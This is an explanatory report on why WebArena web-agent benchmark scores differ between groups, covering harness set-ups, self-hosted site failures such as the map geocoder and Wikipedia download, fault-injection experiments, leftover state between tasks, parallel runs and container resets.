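# Reproducibility of web-agent benchmark results: hosting, environment resets and broken tasks

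## What does a WebArena score measure?

A web agent is an AI system that carries out a written task by operating a web browser. It reads a page, clicks or types something, reads the result, and repeats this until it ends the attempt. Researchers compare web agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic check for each one. WebArena is among the most widely used. Zhou, Xu and colleagues introduced it in *WebArena* (2023) as a set of 812 tasks on copies of ordinary websites that any research group can run on its own computers.

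An agent's WebArena score is its success rate, the number of tasks it passed divided by the number of tasks counted. Two groups can test the same agent and publish different scores because each group runs its own copies of the sites, earlier tasks can leave changes on those copies, and some of the checks that decide whether a task passed are faulty.

### One task, from instruction to verdict

One of WebArena's 812 instructions asks the agent to post the question "whether I need a car in NYC" on a forum modelled on Reddit.

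A language model needs surrounding code, called a harness, to read a web page and click on it. The harness opens a browser with a stored cookie that logs the agent in as a forum member, and turns the page into something the model can read. Zhou and colleagues gave their own agents the accessibility tree, a compact text outline of the page in which every button, link and text field has a number. The model outputs one action, such as a click on element 1582, and the harness performs the action and sends back the new page. To finish this task, the agent has to find the New York section, open the form for a new post, write the question and submit it.

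The harness also sets when a run stops. Zhou and colleagues allowed 30 steps per task and ended a run early if the model repeated an action more than three times on an unchanged page or produced three invalid actions in a row.

Once the agent stops, a program called the evaluator marks the run as a pass or a fail. For the car question, it finds the newest post and checks that its address contains "/f/nyc" and its text contains "a car in NYC". It does not check the route the agent took or the quality of the post. A rambling post containing that phrase would pass, but one that asked "Is it worth driving in New York?" instead would fail.

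### The websites and the tasks

WebArena has six main sites. One is a shop that runs on the open-source software Magento and stocks about 90,000 products, and another is a separate admin panel for managing a store. The other four are a forum with 127,390 posts in 95 sections, a GitLab site for storing and discussing code, with 300 projects, a map of the northeastern United States, and an offline copy of English Wikipedia from May 2023. Zhou and colleagues filled these sites largely with data from their real counterparts.

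*WebArena* avoids the live web because live sites show CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out) and change their content and configuration without warning, so an agent tested in June would face a different test from one tested in March. The abstract of *WebArena-Pro*, a newer benchmark with 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications, also cites the drift of live pages and data between runs.

Agents change the sites they use, even when the sites are self-hosted. A site's state is everything it has stored at a given moment, including its posts, carts, accounts and settings. An agent that posts about cars in New York changes the forum's state. A reset returns the site to its starting state. Zhou and colleagues distribute each site as a Docker image, a package of the site's program and data. The user starts a running copy of the image, called a container. To reset the site, the user deletes the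 container and starts a new one, which Zhou and colleagues estimate takes from a few seconds to a minute.

The 812 tasks come from 241 templates, which are sentences with blanks, so each template yields 3.3 tasks on average. Tasks from the same template can differ a good deal in difficulty. For example, copying every project that belongs to Facebook on GitLab takes much more work than copying a single named project.

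The check on the car question reads the content of a page. WebArena's other checks work as follows:

| Check | Example task | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Name the customer with the most cancellations | The answer "Samantha Jones", with nothing added |
| Must include | Find the name and email that go with a phone number | Any answer containing "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com" |
| Fuzzy match | Compare walking and driving times between two places in Pittsburgh | An answer that a language model judges equivalent to 2h58min on foot and 21min by car |
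| URL match | Open the GitLab merge requests assigned to the user | The browser ends on the address of that list |

For the fuzzy match, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the answer as a teacher would grade a student's, and only a verdict of "correct" earned the point. They compared 40 of its verdicts with their own and agreed with 39. Because 82 tasks, a tenth of the benchmark, need this judge, anyone who repeats the test after the judge model has changed is using a slightly different evaluator.

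Some WebArena tasks are impossible on purpose. For example, the shop gives no telephone number, so an agent asked for one should answer "N/A". These tasks are sound, whereas a broken task can't be scored fairly because its site, wording, reference answer or evaluator is faulty. Even a sound task can be scored incorrectly. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), a human review of a 165-task selection, lists answer formatting and exact string matching among the factors that change a score without any change in what the agent achieved.

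### From 14% to the mid-seventies

The best agent in the 2023 paper used GPT-4 and passed 117 tasks (14.41%). Five computer science graduate students completed 78.24% of a sample containing one task from each of 170 templates. Half of their failures came from misread instructions or incomplete answers or actions, so 100% is not a realistic human baseline.

The 14.41% already shows how much a harness can matter. Zhou and colleagues first ran GPT-4 with a sentence in its prompt telling it to answer "N/A" if it believed a task was impossible. It then gave up on 54.9% of the tasks that were possible, and scored 11.70%. Deleting the sentence gained 22 tasks overall, even though GPT-4 now caught fewer of the impossible ones. (The published percentages imply 36 impossible tasks. A program that answered "N/A" to everything would have scored about 4.4%, not far below the 5.05% of Google's text-bison-001.)

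Scores have since risen to around the human figure. Steel.dev, a vendor that keeps a public tracker of agent results, lists OpenAI's Operator at 58.1% in January 2025, a system built on Anthropic's Claude Code at 68.0% that October, and the agent WebTactix at 74.3% in February 2026. WebTactix's developers calculated their score by excluding 13 tasks as not applicable and dividing 594 passes by the remaining 799 tasks. Over all 812 tasks, the same run scores 73.2%.

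*cotomi Act* (May 2026) reports that its agent scored 75.7% on the full benchmark and 80.4% on the tasks of the human study, where the graduate students scored 78.24%. The lead over the students is only about two points, and the comparison is loose for two reasons. Three annotators checked the automatic verdicts by hand because the scorer had passed some wrong runs and failed some right ones, so the 80.4% did not come from the automatic scorer alone. The two sets of tasks also differ in size, though they probably overlap heavily. The paper counts 179 tasks in the human study, whereas 78.24% is exactly 133 out of 170, the number of templates Zhou and colleagues give.

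Many developers now report scores on *WebArena Verified*, a revised version of the benchmark. It keeps the sites in their containers, but its developers audited all 812 tasks, reworded ambiguous ones and repaired or replaced evaluators. It is a different test from the original, despite the similar name and identical task count. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which a Chinese developer published in November with its own family of agents, compares late-2026 scores on the revised test. NorthCUA-Pro leads at 73.9%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Moonshot's Kimi-K3 at 71.6%, Claude Fable 5 at 71.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 70.3%. Even NorthCUA's smallest model, with 9 billion parameters, reaches 67.2%.

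The strongest systems have similar scores, and NorthCUA-Pro leads the runners-up by only 2.3 points, or 19 tasks. Its average score also doesn't reflect how much worse it does on tasks that need two or more sites, where it passes only 17 of 48 (35%), compared with 76.3% of single-site tasks.

Newer self-hosted tests leave more room for improvement. The best agents in the November edition of *WebArena-Pro* (2026) pass 62.3% of its tasks. These agents pair the coding tools Codex and Claude Code with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

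### Three things "reproducible" can mean

Researchers who call a WebArena score reproducible may mean any of three things, each with different requirements: they can rerun their own test and get the same result, another group can get the same result, or the score supports a fair comparison with another agent.

| Aim | What must stay the same | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating one's own run | Exact model version and settings; harness and prompts; site images and starting state; task list and order; step limit; evaluators and their judge model | Nothing by design, though chance still plays a part |
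| Another group obtaining the same score | All of the above, published in a form outsiders can use, along with the denominator and any hand-corrected verdicts | The people and, if the sites behave alike on them, the machines |
| Comparing two agents fairly | Task list and denominator; site images and starting state; evaluators; step limit; attempts per task; hints about the sites | The agents. If the claim is about models alone, only the model |

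Running the same agent twice can give different results because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. Zhou and colleagues set their models to a fairly high degree of randomness to encourage exploration. To help others replicate the work, they also released a GPT-3.5 result with less randomness (6.28%, compared with 6.16% at the higher setting) and the trajectories, which are step-by-step records of what each agent saw and did. The two GPT-3.5 scores differ by one task, although even runs with equal scores can solve different sets of tasks.

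The most common obstacle for another group trying to reproduce a score is that it may not be able to tell which model to load. Steel.dev's notes on its tracker entries describe two examples. The WebOperator paper names a version of GPT-4o that does not appear among OpenAI's documented releases. WebTactix's public code specifies "deepseek-chat", a label that the provider can point at a new model at any time. A second group could follow either set of instructions exactly and still test a different agent.

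If one group runs two agents on the same copies of the sites with the same checks, the ranking can be sound even if nobody else ever reproduces the exact percentages. For example, *CI4A* (2026) rebuilt the visible part of WebArena's sites with a different library of buttons and menus, keeping the content and layout, to test a new way for agents to operate pages. Agents that all ran on the rebuilt pages can be compared with one another, but their scores do not belong in a table of ordinary WebArena results.

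Even perfectly repeatable scores may not be comparable, because a score also depends on the interface through which the model uses the web. In *Web$hell*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on WebArena Verified with four different interfaces. Its success rate ranged from 26.4% to 67.9%. The lowest score came from an interface built for reading search results, whose cleaned-up text often leaves out the buttons and forms that a WebArena task requires. This range is far wider than the gaps between the leading models in the NorthCUA table, so a higher score is weak evidence that one model is better than another unless both ran in the same harness.

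For example, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 tie at 71.6% in that table, but their scores come from different test set-ups. NorthCUA's developers ran GPT-6 Astra themselves, with a limit of 100 steps, and took Kimi-K3's figure from a published source. The two models may well be equally good at these tasks, but the tie is weak evidence of that.

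## Does it matter where the websites are hosted?

Hosting matters most when part of a site stops working. Several research groups could not get WebArena's map or its copy of Wikipedia to work, so they left out the tasks that use them. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) found that an agent passed less than half as many tasks when the sites were made to return errors. There is much less evidence about ordinary differences between working copies, such as pages loading a second slower from a distant server.

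### Ways to run the sites

In August 2023, Zhou and colleagues released the sites as containers that a group can download and run on its own computer. That November they added an Amazon Machine Image (AMI), a stored copy of a server with every site already installed. Anyone with an Amazon cloud account can start a server from it and get the same files as every other user.

The AMI saves a good deal of work because the containers are large. *Environments*, part of the documentation for WebArena Verified, lists the original sizes as 117 GB for the shop, 107 GB for the forum, 155 GB for GitLab and 19.9 GB for the shop's admin panel, about 400 GB in total. ServiceNow, the software company that maintains WebArena Verified, has reduced these four images to about 56 GB. Wikipedia and the map need separate downloads of about 100 GB and 60 GB.

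A group can also run the containers on a rented server. It then has more choice of provider and software than with the AMI, but has to install the sites itself. Feng, Sharma and Maamari (2026) used a rented server in *Environment Maps* to test whether a structured description of a site helps an agent use it, and they reset all the containers before each evaluation run.

Zhou and colleagues also put demonstration copies online so that newcomers could try the code without installing anything. They tell users to set up their own sites for evaluations, because the demonstration sites are only for browsing. One danger is that strangers share the demonstration sites, so if one visitor leaves a product in the shopping cart, the next visitor's agent may find it there.

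### Problems that researchers have reported

Each group's copies of the websites have their own addresses. Before a test, the user enters these addresses in the harness's settings and runs a script that writes them into a separate file for each task. A second script logs in to the sites and saves the cookies.

These scripts can't correct an address that someone has typed into a reference answer. In *Surfer 2*, a report on H Company's agent, Andreux, Bakler and colleagues (2025) replaced such an address in task 293 with a placeholder that accepts other domains. This kind of fault can arise with GitLab because the command it gives users for copying a project contains the site's own address. An agent that reads the command correctly from its group's copy of GitLab will fail if the reference answer contains another server's address.

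If a page is slow, the harness may also capture it before it has finished loading. The model then gets an outline in which a button or a search result is missing, and may act as if it doesn't exist. The developers of the agent AutoManual added an empty action after each step to give the page time to finish loading. This change is in their own version of WebArena's code, which is listed in the open-source software catalogue ecosyste.ms.

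The same version contains a fix for the forum's rate limit, which restricts how often a user can post. Agents can hit this limit because they do many posting tasks in a row. The limit is part of the forum's software, so it applies on any host, but agents are more likely to reach it on a faster set-up.

Some agents can't connect to a research group's copies of a benchmark's websites at all. In *WebChoreArena*, Miyai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wrote 532 harder tasks for four of WebArena's sites. They wanted to test OpenAI's Operator on these tasks but couldn't, because it failed to establish a secure connection to their copies of the sites. They don't explain why, but a likely cause is that WebArena's copies normally use unencrypted web addresses, which a commercial agent may refuse to open. Operator already had a published WebArena score, so it could evidently run on some other copies.

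A result can also depend on what else the agent's computer can reach. Feng and colleagues gave their agent a command line and web tools as well as the browser. In early tests, its success rate fell significantly when they removed everything except the file tools, because it could no longer query web services or run scripts. They don't report the size of the drop, and it is unclear how many of those queries went to the open internet rather than to WebArena's own sites. In principle, an agent with internet access could look up a driving time in Pittsburgh on a live map instead of using WebArena's, so a group that blocked outside traffic would give its agent a harder test.

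### Problems that are plausible but undocumented

Other problems follow from how the software works, although none of these groups describes a case.

Magento, the software behind both shop sites, stores the site's address in its settings and uses it to build links. If the setting still contains the address of an earlier server, the home page may load normally, but clicking a product can send the browser to the wrong machine. The agent would then fail the task, or complete it on a different copy of the shop, which the evaluator wouldn't check.

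A wrong port number has a similar effect. The port number is the part of an address that identifies which program on a computer to connect to. Zhou and colleagues' instructions put the map on port 3000. ServiceNow's *Map*, the documentation page for WebArena Verified's map, puts it on port 3030, although one line of the quick-start instructions still gives port 3000.

A slow site can make an agent fail a task by running out of time. Feng and colleagues allowed 30 steps per task and set a timeout of 180 seconds. If the timeout covers the whole task, an agent that uses every step has six seconds per step, including the time the model takes to respond. A server that added two seconds to every step would use a third of that time. Kim and colleagues set much looser limits, 75 seconds to open a page and 60 minutes per task, so moderately slow sites are unlikely to have ended many of their runs.

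A test can also begin before the sites are ready. ServiceNow's start command avoids this by waiting until the site's services are running, but it has an option to skip the wait.

Too little memory could cause both slow pages and errors. ServiceNow recommends at least 4 GB of memory for the map alone, plus 4 GB of swap space, which is disk space used when memory runs out. Disk is far slower than memory, so a server that relies on swap space may take many seconds to respond. If the swap space also runs out, the operating system may shut down one of the site's programs. The fault is easy to miss because other pages can keep working.

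If the websites run on a cloud server with a public address, anyone can reach them unless the server's owner restricts access. Every copy of WebArena starts with the same user accounts, and the public code can log in to them. A stranger who found the server could change a cart or write a forum post during a run. A firewall that admits only the research group's computers would prevent this, but resetting the sites before the run would not.

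### The map that stopped finding places

The best-documented hosting failure in WebArena is the map. According to ServiceNow, the original map set-up needed five separate containers, each with its own configuration and data. A tile server supplied the images that make up the visible map, a geocoder turned place names into coordinates, and the other three containers calculated routes for cars, bicycles and pedestrians.

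With this arrangement, part of the map can fail while the rest still works. If the geocoder stops, the page can still open and show a normal-looking map, but the agent can't find a place by name. It then also fails most routing tasks, because it usually has to look up the start and destination first.

Miyai and colleagues write that location searches on WebArena's map stopped returning results in April 2025. Several users reported the same error on WebArena's GitHub page. Miyai and colleagues left the map out of their new benchmark, partly for this reason.

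Two more groups described trouble with the map that October. Andreux and colleagues had to repair it by hand before they could test Surfer 2, which scored 69.6% on WebArena. Their appendix on WebArena doesn't describe the repairs, so another group can't tell whether its own map behaves the same way. Kara and colleagues left out the map tasks, citing set-up problems. Miyai and colleagues count 684 tasks without the map, but Kara and colleagues ran 660, so even groups that drop the map can end up running different tests.

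It is unclear whether the April 2025 failure came from a server that users did not control. The missing search results point to the geocoder, but Miyai and colleagues don't say which service failed or who ran it. Several users had the same problem, which suggests a shared cause. Many copies of the map may have sent their searches to the same outside server, or the files everyone had downloaded may have contained a fault that only appeared after some time. If the cause was an outside server, the groups involved weren't hosting the whole benchmark themselves, and the map could have changed without any change to the files on their own machines.

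ServiceNow has since combined the map's services in a single container, so users no longer have to connect five containers to one another. It announced a beta version on 2 February 2026, according to the copy of the project's page on ecosyste.ms. Users still have to download about 60 GB of map data, and ServiceNow recommends at least 200 GB of disk space.

ServiceNow says that the new map offers geocoding and that the container includes all the services, but its list of the programs in the container doesn't include a geocoder. The programs listed are the website, two databases, the tile server and the three routing services. The list of data files doesn't include any geocoding data either. These lists may be incomplete, but given what happened in 2025, a group should search for a few places with the container cut off from the internet before relying on the map.

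A working map can noticeably change an agent's score. Feng and colleagues included 109 tasks that use only the map. Without any description of the sites, their agent passed 32.1% of these tasks, compared with 14.2% of all 812. Leaving out the map-only tasks would have lowered its score to about 11.4%.

Miyai and colleagues found that the map's results were hard to repeat even while it still worked. A search for "CMU" returned a slightly different location from a search for "Carnegie Mellon University". The results could also depend on which part of the map was visible. Two groups with identical servers could therefore get different results if their harnesses used browser windows of different sizes.

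The wording of a map search also mattered. "Cafe near NYU" worked, but "Starbucks near NYU" did not, because the search accepted only a type of place before "near". Installing a new container won't necessarily fix these problems, since they come from how the map handles searches.

### The Wikipedia file that would not download

Kim and colleagues wanted to run all 812 tasks of WebArena Verified but could not download the Wikipedia data. They left out the 23 tasks that needed it and calculated their success rates from the other 789.

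These tasks make up 2.8% of the benchmark. If an agent would have passed all or none of them, its score on the full benchmark could differ from the published one by up to about two points. This effect is small but similar in size to the gap between the leading systems on WebArena Verified. Kim and colleagues ran all their interfaces on the same 789 tasks, so the missing file doesn't make their comparison unfair. It matters only when someone compares their scores with results on all 812 tasks.

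Kim and colleagues don't say why the download failed. With a file of about 100 GB, the cause could be a missing link, a broken connection or a lack of disk space. A self-hosted benchmark still depends on other people's servers until a research group has downloaded every file, so a group that wants to repeat its test in two years should keep its own copy.

It should also record which edition it has. The 2023 paper describes a copy of Wikipedia from May 2023, but the address in Zhou and colleagues' set-up instructions contains the date 2022-05. An article may have changed between those dates.

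### What happens when pages return errors

The map and Wikipedia failures removed whole groups of tasks. Temporary faults are harder to notice, because the site works again a moment later and the log shows only that the agent failed.

Kara and colleagues built WAREX to measure how agents cope with such faults. It adds them to an existing benchmark without changing the agent or the sites. WAREX places a proxy, a program that relays web traffic, between the agent's browser and the website. The proxy forwards each page request to the site and can then return the page unchanged, delay it or replace it with an error. The user chooses the type of fault and when it occurs, such as on the first visit to a page, on every third visit or at random.

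The WebArena experiment used an agent called SteP, with GPT-4o as its model and a limit of 20 steps. Kara and colleagues first ran it without the proxy and then with a proxy that caused no faults. After that they tested three kinds of fault:

- **Network error:** the proxy waits ten seconds and shows an error page instead of the requested one.
- **Server error:** the proxy returns error code 500, which normally means that something has gone wrong on the site's own server.
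- **JavaScript delay:** the proxy holds back the code that makes buttons and menus work for ten seconds, so the page looks incomplete or doesn't respond.

They repeated the network and server errors with an extra instruction that told the agent to refresh the page after a temporary error. They also ran the experiment on two other benchmarks, each with its own agent. REAL has 112 tasks on imitations of commercial websites, and WebVoyager has 643 tasks on live ones. The success rates were as follows:

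| Condition | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy without faults | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42% |
| Network error | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2% |
| Network error, told to refresh | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41% |
| Server error | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Server error, told to refresh | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41% |

On WebArena, SteP passed 70% fewer tasks with the network error and 57% fewer with the server error. The agent mostly gave up early, taking about three steps per task with either error, compared with 12.6 without one. A person who saw the same error page would probably have reloaded it.

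Some of the remaining passes may have come from the agent giving up. SteP scored 3.7% under network errors, no better than the roughly 4.4% an agent would score on the full benchmark by calling every task impossible. A group that looked only at the final score might mistake a broken connection for a very weak agent.

The instruction to refresh removed almost all of the effect of both errors on WebVoyager, but recovered only about half of the loss or less on WebArena. It didn't help with network errors on REAL, where the scores with and without it differ by one task. The damage from an unreliable server therefore depends heavily on the agent and its prompt. Two agents tested on the same faulty copies could swap places in a ranking because only one had been told to refresh pages.

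These results show how much errors hurt an agent's performance when they occur, but not how often they occur on a normal WebArena server. Kara and colleagues deliberately chose severe faults. SteP was also a weak agent by current standards. Its score of 12.4% without faults is below that of the best agent in the 2023 paper, although the task lists differ. The agents that now pass around 70% of tasks may recover better from a failed page.

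The JavaScript test roughly shows how slow a page can be before agents do worse. The agents on WebArena and REAL did notably worse when the delay was longer than five seconds, while WebVoyager's agent did worse only when it was longer than 30 seconds. Kara and colleagues link this difference to the software that controlled the browser, which was Playwright for the first two agents and Selenium for the third. WebArena's original harness also uses Playwright. But the three agents also worked on different websites, so the experiment can't show that Playwright was the cause.

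The run with a fault-free proxy comes closest to testing ordinary delay. The proxy made tasks take about 10% longer on average across the experiments, and Kara and colleagues found no loss of accuracy. A WebArena task took 160 seconds with the proxy, so a 10% increase would be about 15 seconds, or slightly more than one second per step. This is some evidence that a small, steady delay does little harm, but it is not strong, because SteP passed only about 80 of the 660 tasks and a loss of one or two percentage points would have been hard to distinguish from chance.

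### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these groups reports testing the same agent on both a local and a cloud copy of WebArena. Comparing scores between groups can't isolate the effect of hosting, because the groups also used different models, harnesses and task lists.

A useful experiment would change only where the websites are hosted. The harness would run on one computer throughout, with the same version of the model. In one condition, the sites would run on a second computer in the same room. In the other, they would run from identical images on a cloud server in a distant region, with the same amount of memory and processing power. The researchers would reset every site before each run, use the same task order, and record each page's load time and every timeout and error.

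An experiment comparing hosting locations would need repeated runs, because an agent's score varies by chance even on the same computer. For an agent that passes 70% of 812 independent tasks, the standard deviation of the score from one run is at most about 1.6 percentage points. With five runs in each location, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about three points but would often miss a difference of one point.

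A third condition would help explain any difference. The researchers could keep the sites on the local computer and use a proxy like WAREX's to add the delay measured on the cloud server. If the score fell as much as it did in the cloud, the delay would be the likely cause. If it fell only in the cloud, the researchers should look for wrong addresses, server errors or visits from outsiders.

Researchers could also increase the delay in stages, for example from a tenth of a second to one, five and ten seconds. This would show how slow a site can become before an agent's score drops. Other groups could then measure their own page-loading times to check whether their sites are fast enough, without repeating the experiment.

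## How can one task change the result of the next, and what does a reset undo?

If an agent leaves a product in the cart or a post on the forum and nobody resets the site, the next task starts with those changes in place. Its evaluator may then read the altered data and fail a correct run or pass an incorrect one. A reset removes changes stored on the site, but not those stored elsewhere, such as in the agent's browser.

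No published test appears to have run the same agent on WebArena with and without resets, so the size of the effect on scores is unmeasured, although it is easy to show how the effect arises.

### An example on the forum

Suppose an agent attempts the car question three times and then starts task 28 from Zhou and colleagues' set, with no forum reset in between. Task 28 asks how many comments by the user who made the latest post in the Worcester section have more downvotes than upvotes. AutoManual gives the correct answer on a fresh forum as 1, correcting the original reference answer of 0.

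| Run | What the agent does | Verdict without resets | Verdict with a reset before each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car question, attempt 1 | Posts the question in the Worcester section by mistake | Fail | Fail |
| Car question, attempt 2 | Posts the question in the New York section | Pass | Pass |
| Car question, attempt 3 | Gives up without posting | Pass (false positive) | Fail |
| Task 28 | Counts the right user's comments correctly | Fail (false negative) | Pass |

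On the third attempt, the newest post on the forum is still the correct one from the second attempt, so an agent that does nothing passes.

By the time task 28 starts, the latest post in the Worcester section is the misplaced car question, posted from the account that every WebArena agent uses on the forum. The agent follows the instruction and counts that account's unpopular comments. The reference answer is one, so the run fails unless the account has exactly one unpopular comment.

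The success rate is two out of four with or without resets because the two wrong verdicts cancel out. An unchanged total therefore doesn't rule out an effect from carried-over state.

Zhou and colleagues point out that many tasks only read information, so a site doesn't always need a reset afterwards. Task 28, for example, leaves the forum unchanged, but it still needs a clean forum to start from.

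Similar problems can occur on the other sites. In one of Zhou and colleagues' shop tasks, the agent must report the status of the customer's latest order, which may change once an agent buys something. In a GitLab task, the agent must create an empty repository called awesome_llm_reading. If an earlier attempt has already created it, GitLab won't allow a second repository with that name under the same account, and a careful agent might report that the task is impossible. An evaluator that only checked whether the repository existed would then pass an agent that did nothing.

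Earlier posts can block later ones, because all the agents share one account and the forum limits how often an account can post. AutoManual raised the limit to 15 messages every five minutes by marking the account as trusted in the forum's database. That change was made inside the running container, so a group that replaces the container has to make it again. ServiceNow removed the limit from its own forum image.

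### The order of the tasks

WebArena's official instructions, in the copy on ecosyste.ms, tell users to reset the sites after running all 812 tasks. Only the first task on each site is then certain to start from the stored data, because each later task starts from the state the earlier ones left.

The order of the tasks can therefore affect the score. If the tasks are run in numerical order, task 28 comes long before tasks 603 and 608, which ask the agent to post a question about New York apartments wherever it is likely to get an answer. If a group shuffles the tasks, an agent could post one of these questions in the Worcester section before task 28 begins.

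The state of the sites also depends on the agent. An agent that completes most tasks leaves many new posts, orders and repositories, while one that gives up early leaves few. Two agents can therefore face different versions of a late task, even if both started from identical images and attempted the tasks in the same sequence. Resetting the sites between runs doesn't remove this difference, because it builds up during each run.

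BrowserGym, a harness that runs several web benchmarks through the same interface, partly addresses the problem. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) describes a dependency graph for WebArena that records which tasks should finish before others start. For example, a graph could put task 28 before any task that adds a post to the Worcester section. Tasks with no link between them can run in any order.

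A dependency graph can account for the changes that tasks ask for, but not for agents' mistakes. The car question belongs in the New York section, so there would be no reason to place it after task 28 in the graph, but a post that an agent put in the wrong section could still make the count wrong.

Another precaution is to run the tasks in the same order every time. *One Rollout Is All You Get* (2026), a study of agents that adapt during a test, uses 108 WebArena tasks in three rounds. Every run follows the same shuffled order, and the sites are reset to their starting state between rounds. Changes can still carry over from one task to the next within a round, but differences between runs can't come from a different task order.

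### Agents running at the same time

At about 160 seconds per task, as in Kara and colleagues' experiment, running the full benchmark one task at a time takes 36 hours. Running four at a time would cut this to nine hours.

AgentLab, BrowserGym's companion tool for running experiments, can run up to 20 tasks at once on a laptop and 50 to 100 on a large server. On WebArena, Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues found that dependencies between tasks limit it to two to four tasks at once. The public registry entry for *WebArena Verified* also gives a maximum of four. This may be because agents can change four of the six sites. If the tasks on each of those sites have to run one after another, only about four can run at once.

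Without a limit on how many run at once, agents can interfere with one another. WebArena's agents all use the same customer account, and the shop stores a logged-in customer's cart on its server, so the agents share a cart. If one agent adds a lamp just before another checks out with a phone case, the order contains both products, and the agent buying the lamp then finds an empty cart. Both runs may fail, although each agent could have completed its task alone.

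Collisions also matter in training, where an agent learns from how its own runs are judged. In *WEBSERV*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticise an earlier training system, WebAgent-R1, for letting several agents use the same web server. They write that this can cause interference and make training unstable. For instance, one agent may get a reward for a post that another agent wrote.

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes a set-up that can run five tasks at once, each on its own complete copy of the WebArena Verified sites. Each copy is also reset separately, so that one task's changes don't affect another. To measure speed, the researchers ran one task at a time on a single copy, because parallel tasks compete for the same processor and memory.

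Some newer benchmarks let agents share a site safely. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), for example, links each agent's data to a cookie in its browser.

### Repeated attempts

Researchers often give an agent several attempts at each task. Andreux and colleagues report that Surfer 2 passed 69.6% of WebArena's tasks in one attempt (pass@1) and 84.9% in at least one of ten attempts (pass@10). The second figure measures the value of extra attempts only if every attempt starts from the same state. Andreux and colleagues list leftover state from earlier runs as one of WebArena's difficulties.

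Without resets, an agent's average pass rate over several attempts can rise sharply. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of posting the car question correctly and otherwise stops without posting. With a reset before each of ten attempts, it passes seven on average. Without resets, every attempt after the first success also passes, because a correct post is still the newest one on the forum. Attempt number *i* then fails only if all the attempts so far have failed, which has probability 0.3 to the power of *i*. The expected pass rate over ten attempts is therefore about 96%.

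In this example, pass@10 is the same with or without resets, because it needs only one success. But skipping resets can raise pass@10 on tasks that an agent can complete in stages. One WebArena task asks for a new forum section named Karaoke, with a particular description and sidebar. If the first attempt creates the section but leaves out the sidebar, the second attempt can add it and pass. Both attempts might have failed from a clean start.

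Leftover state can also lower pass@10. If the first attempt deletes something that the task needs, the other nine attempts may have no chance.

*SWE-Residual* (2026) deliberately starts coding agents from the files that an earlier agent left after a failed attempt at the same request. This tests whether an agent can recover from another agent's mistakes, a useful skill that an ordinary WebArena score doesn't measure.

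A group may also repeat attempts without intending to. AgentLab automatically relaunches tasks that stop because of a technical fault, up to three times. If the fault occurs after the agent has submitted an order, the new attempt starts with that order already in the shop unless the group resets the site first.

### What happens during a reset

Docker never changes an image when a site runs. It adds an empty layer on top of the image and saves everything the site writes in that layer, including new posts, orders and uploaded files. Deleting the container deletes the layer. To reset one of WebArena's original sites, a group takes these steps:

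1. Replace the site's container with a new one from the original image.
2. Wait until the database and the website respond.
3. Enter the site's address again if the site keeps it in its own settings.
4. Log in to the site again and save the new cookies.

Stopping a container and starting it again is not enough, because the layer with the changes survives.

The new login is necessary because a saved cookie refers to a session stored in the old container, and the new container may have no record of it. The agent would then visit the shop as an anonymous customer and find no orders.

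Deleting a container leaves its volumes in place, because Docker stores volumes outside the container so that their data survives. Any changes a task made to that data survive too. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by putting all the data inside their images. ServiceNow keeps the Wikipedia and map data in volumes and provides a separate command to delete them. Leaving those volumes in place probably does little harm, because Lu and colleagues describe the tasks on those two sites as read-only.

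ServiceNow made its images smaller partly to speed up resets. Its documentation has given two sets of reduced sizes:

| Site | Original image | Earlier reduced image | Current image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 117 GB | 17.8 GB | 13.3 GB |
| Shop admin panel | 19.9 GB | 4.98 GB | 2.9 GB |
| Forum | 107 GB | 19 GB | 8.41 GB |
| GitLab | 155 GB | 34 GB | 31.6 GB |

A small image can still be slow to start. In its earlier instructions, ServiceNow tells users to wait about 30 seconds for the admin panel and two to three minutes for the forum, which first has to unpack its data. Both images contain a compressed copy of the starting database, which the site can restore during a reset. ServiceNow also lets the harness log in by adding a line to each web request, so the harness doesn't have to collect new cookies through the login page.

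ServiceNow's *Environment Control* page describes a small program inside each container that accepts commands over the network. A harness can use it to check whether the site is healthy, change the site's settings or reset it. Previously, groups had to run set-up commands inside the container through Docker. Those commands could change between versions, and some cloud services don't allow that kind of access. The example reset command doesn't include a password, so groups should keep the program's port closed to the public internet.

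BrowserGym lets the harness run resets automatically. Its function prepare_backend() checks the addresses and login details and then runs whatever reset the benchmark needs. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues give the example of an agent that changes the user's bio. The reset restores the old bio before the next agent starts. AgentLab can run the agents in a study one after another, with a reset between them.

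Lu and colleagues built WEBSERV to make resets cheap enough for training, which can require thousands of runs. Docker normally copies a whole file when a site changes any part of it. This is wasteful for a database, because its files can be several gigabytes in size. WEBSERV uses different container software, called Incus, with a storage system that copies only the changed blocks of a file. For the WebArena shop, the measurements were as follows:

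| Per container | WEBSERV | Docker |
|---|---|---|
| Launch time | 1.78 seconds | 8.96 seconds |
| Extra storage | 28 MiB | 6.78 GiB |
| Memory | 1.74 GiB | 1.63 GiB |

Lu and colleagues also describe the start-up as "sub-second", but they measured 1.78 seconds. It is unclear whether either launch time includes the wait for the shop to become usable. Elsewhere in the paper, they say a shop container takes about a minute to start with Docker.

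The saving in storage is much larger than the saving in time. Two hundred shops would need about 5.5 GiB of extra storage with WEBSERV and more than 1,300 GiB with Docker. They would still need about 350 GiB of memory, which requires a large server. Lu and colleagues used one with 1,024 GiB.

Saving a computer's memory along with its disk can also shorten a reset. *Gym-Anything* (2026), a system that turns ordinary software into test environments, can restore a virtual machine with its programs already running in about three seconds. Restoring only the disk takes two to five minutes, because the machine has to start up again.

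### What a reset can miss

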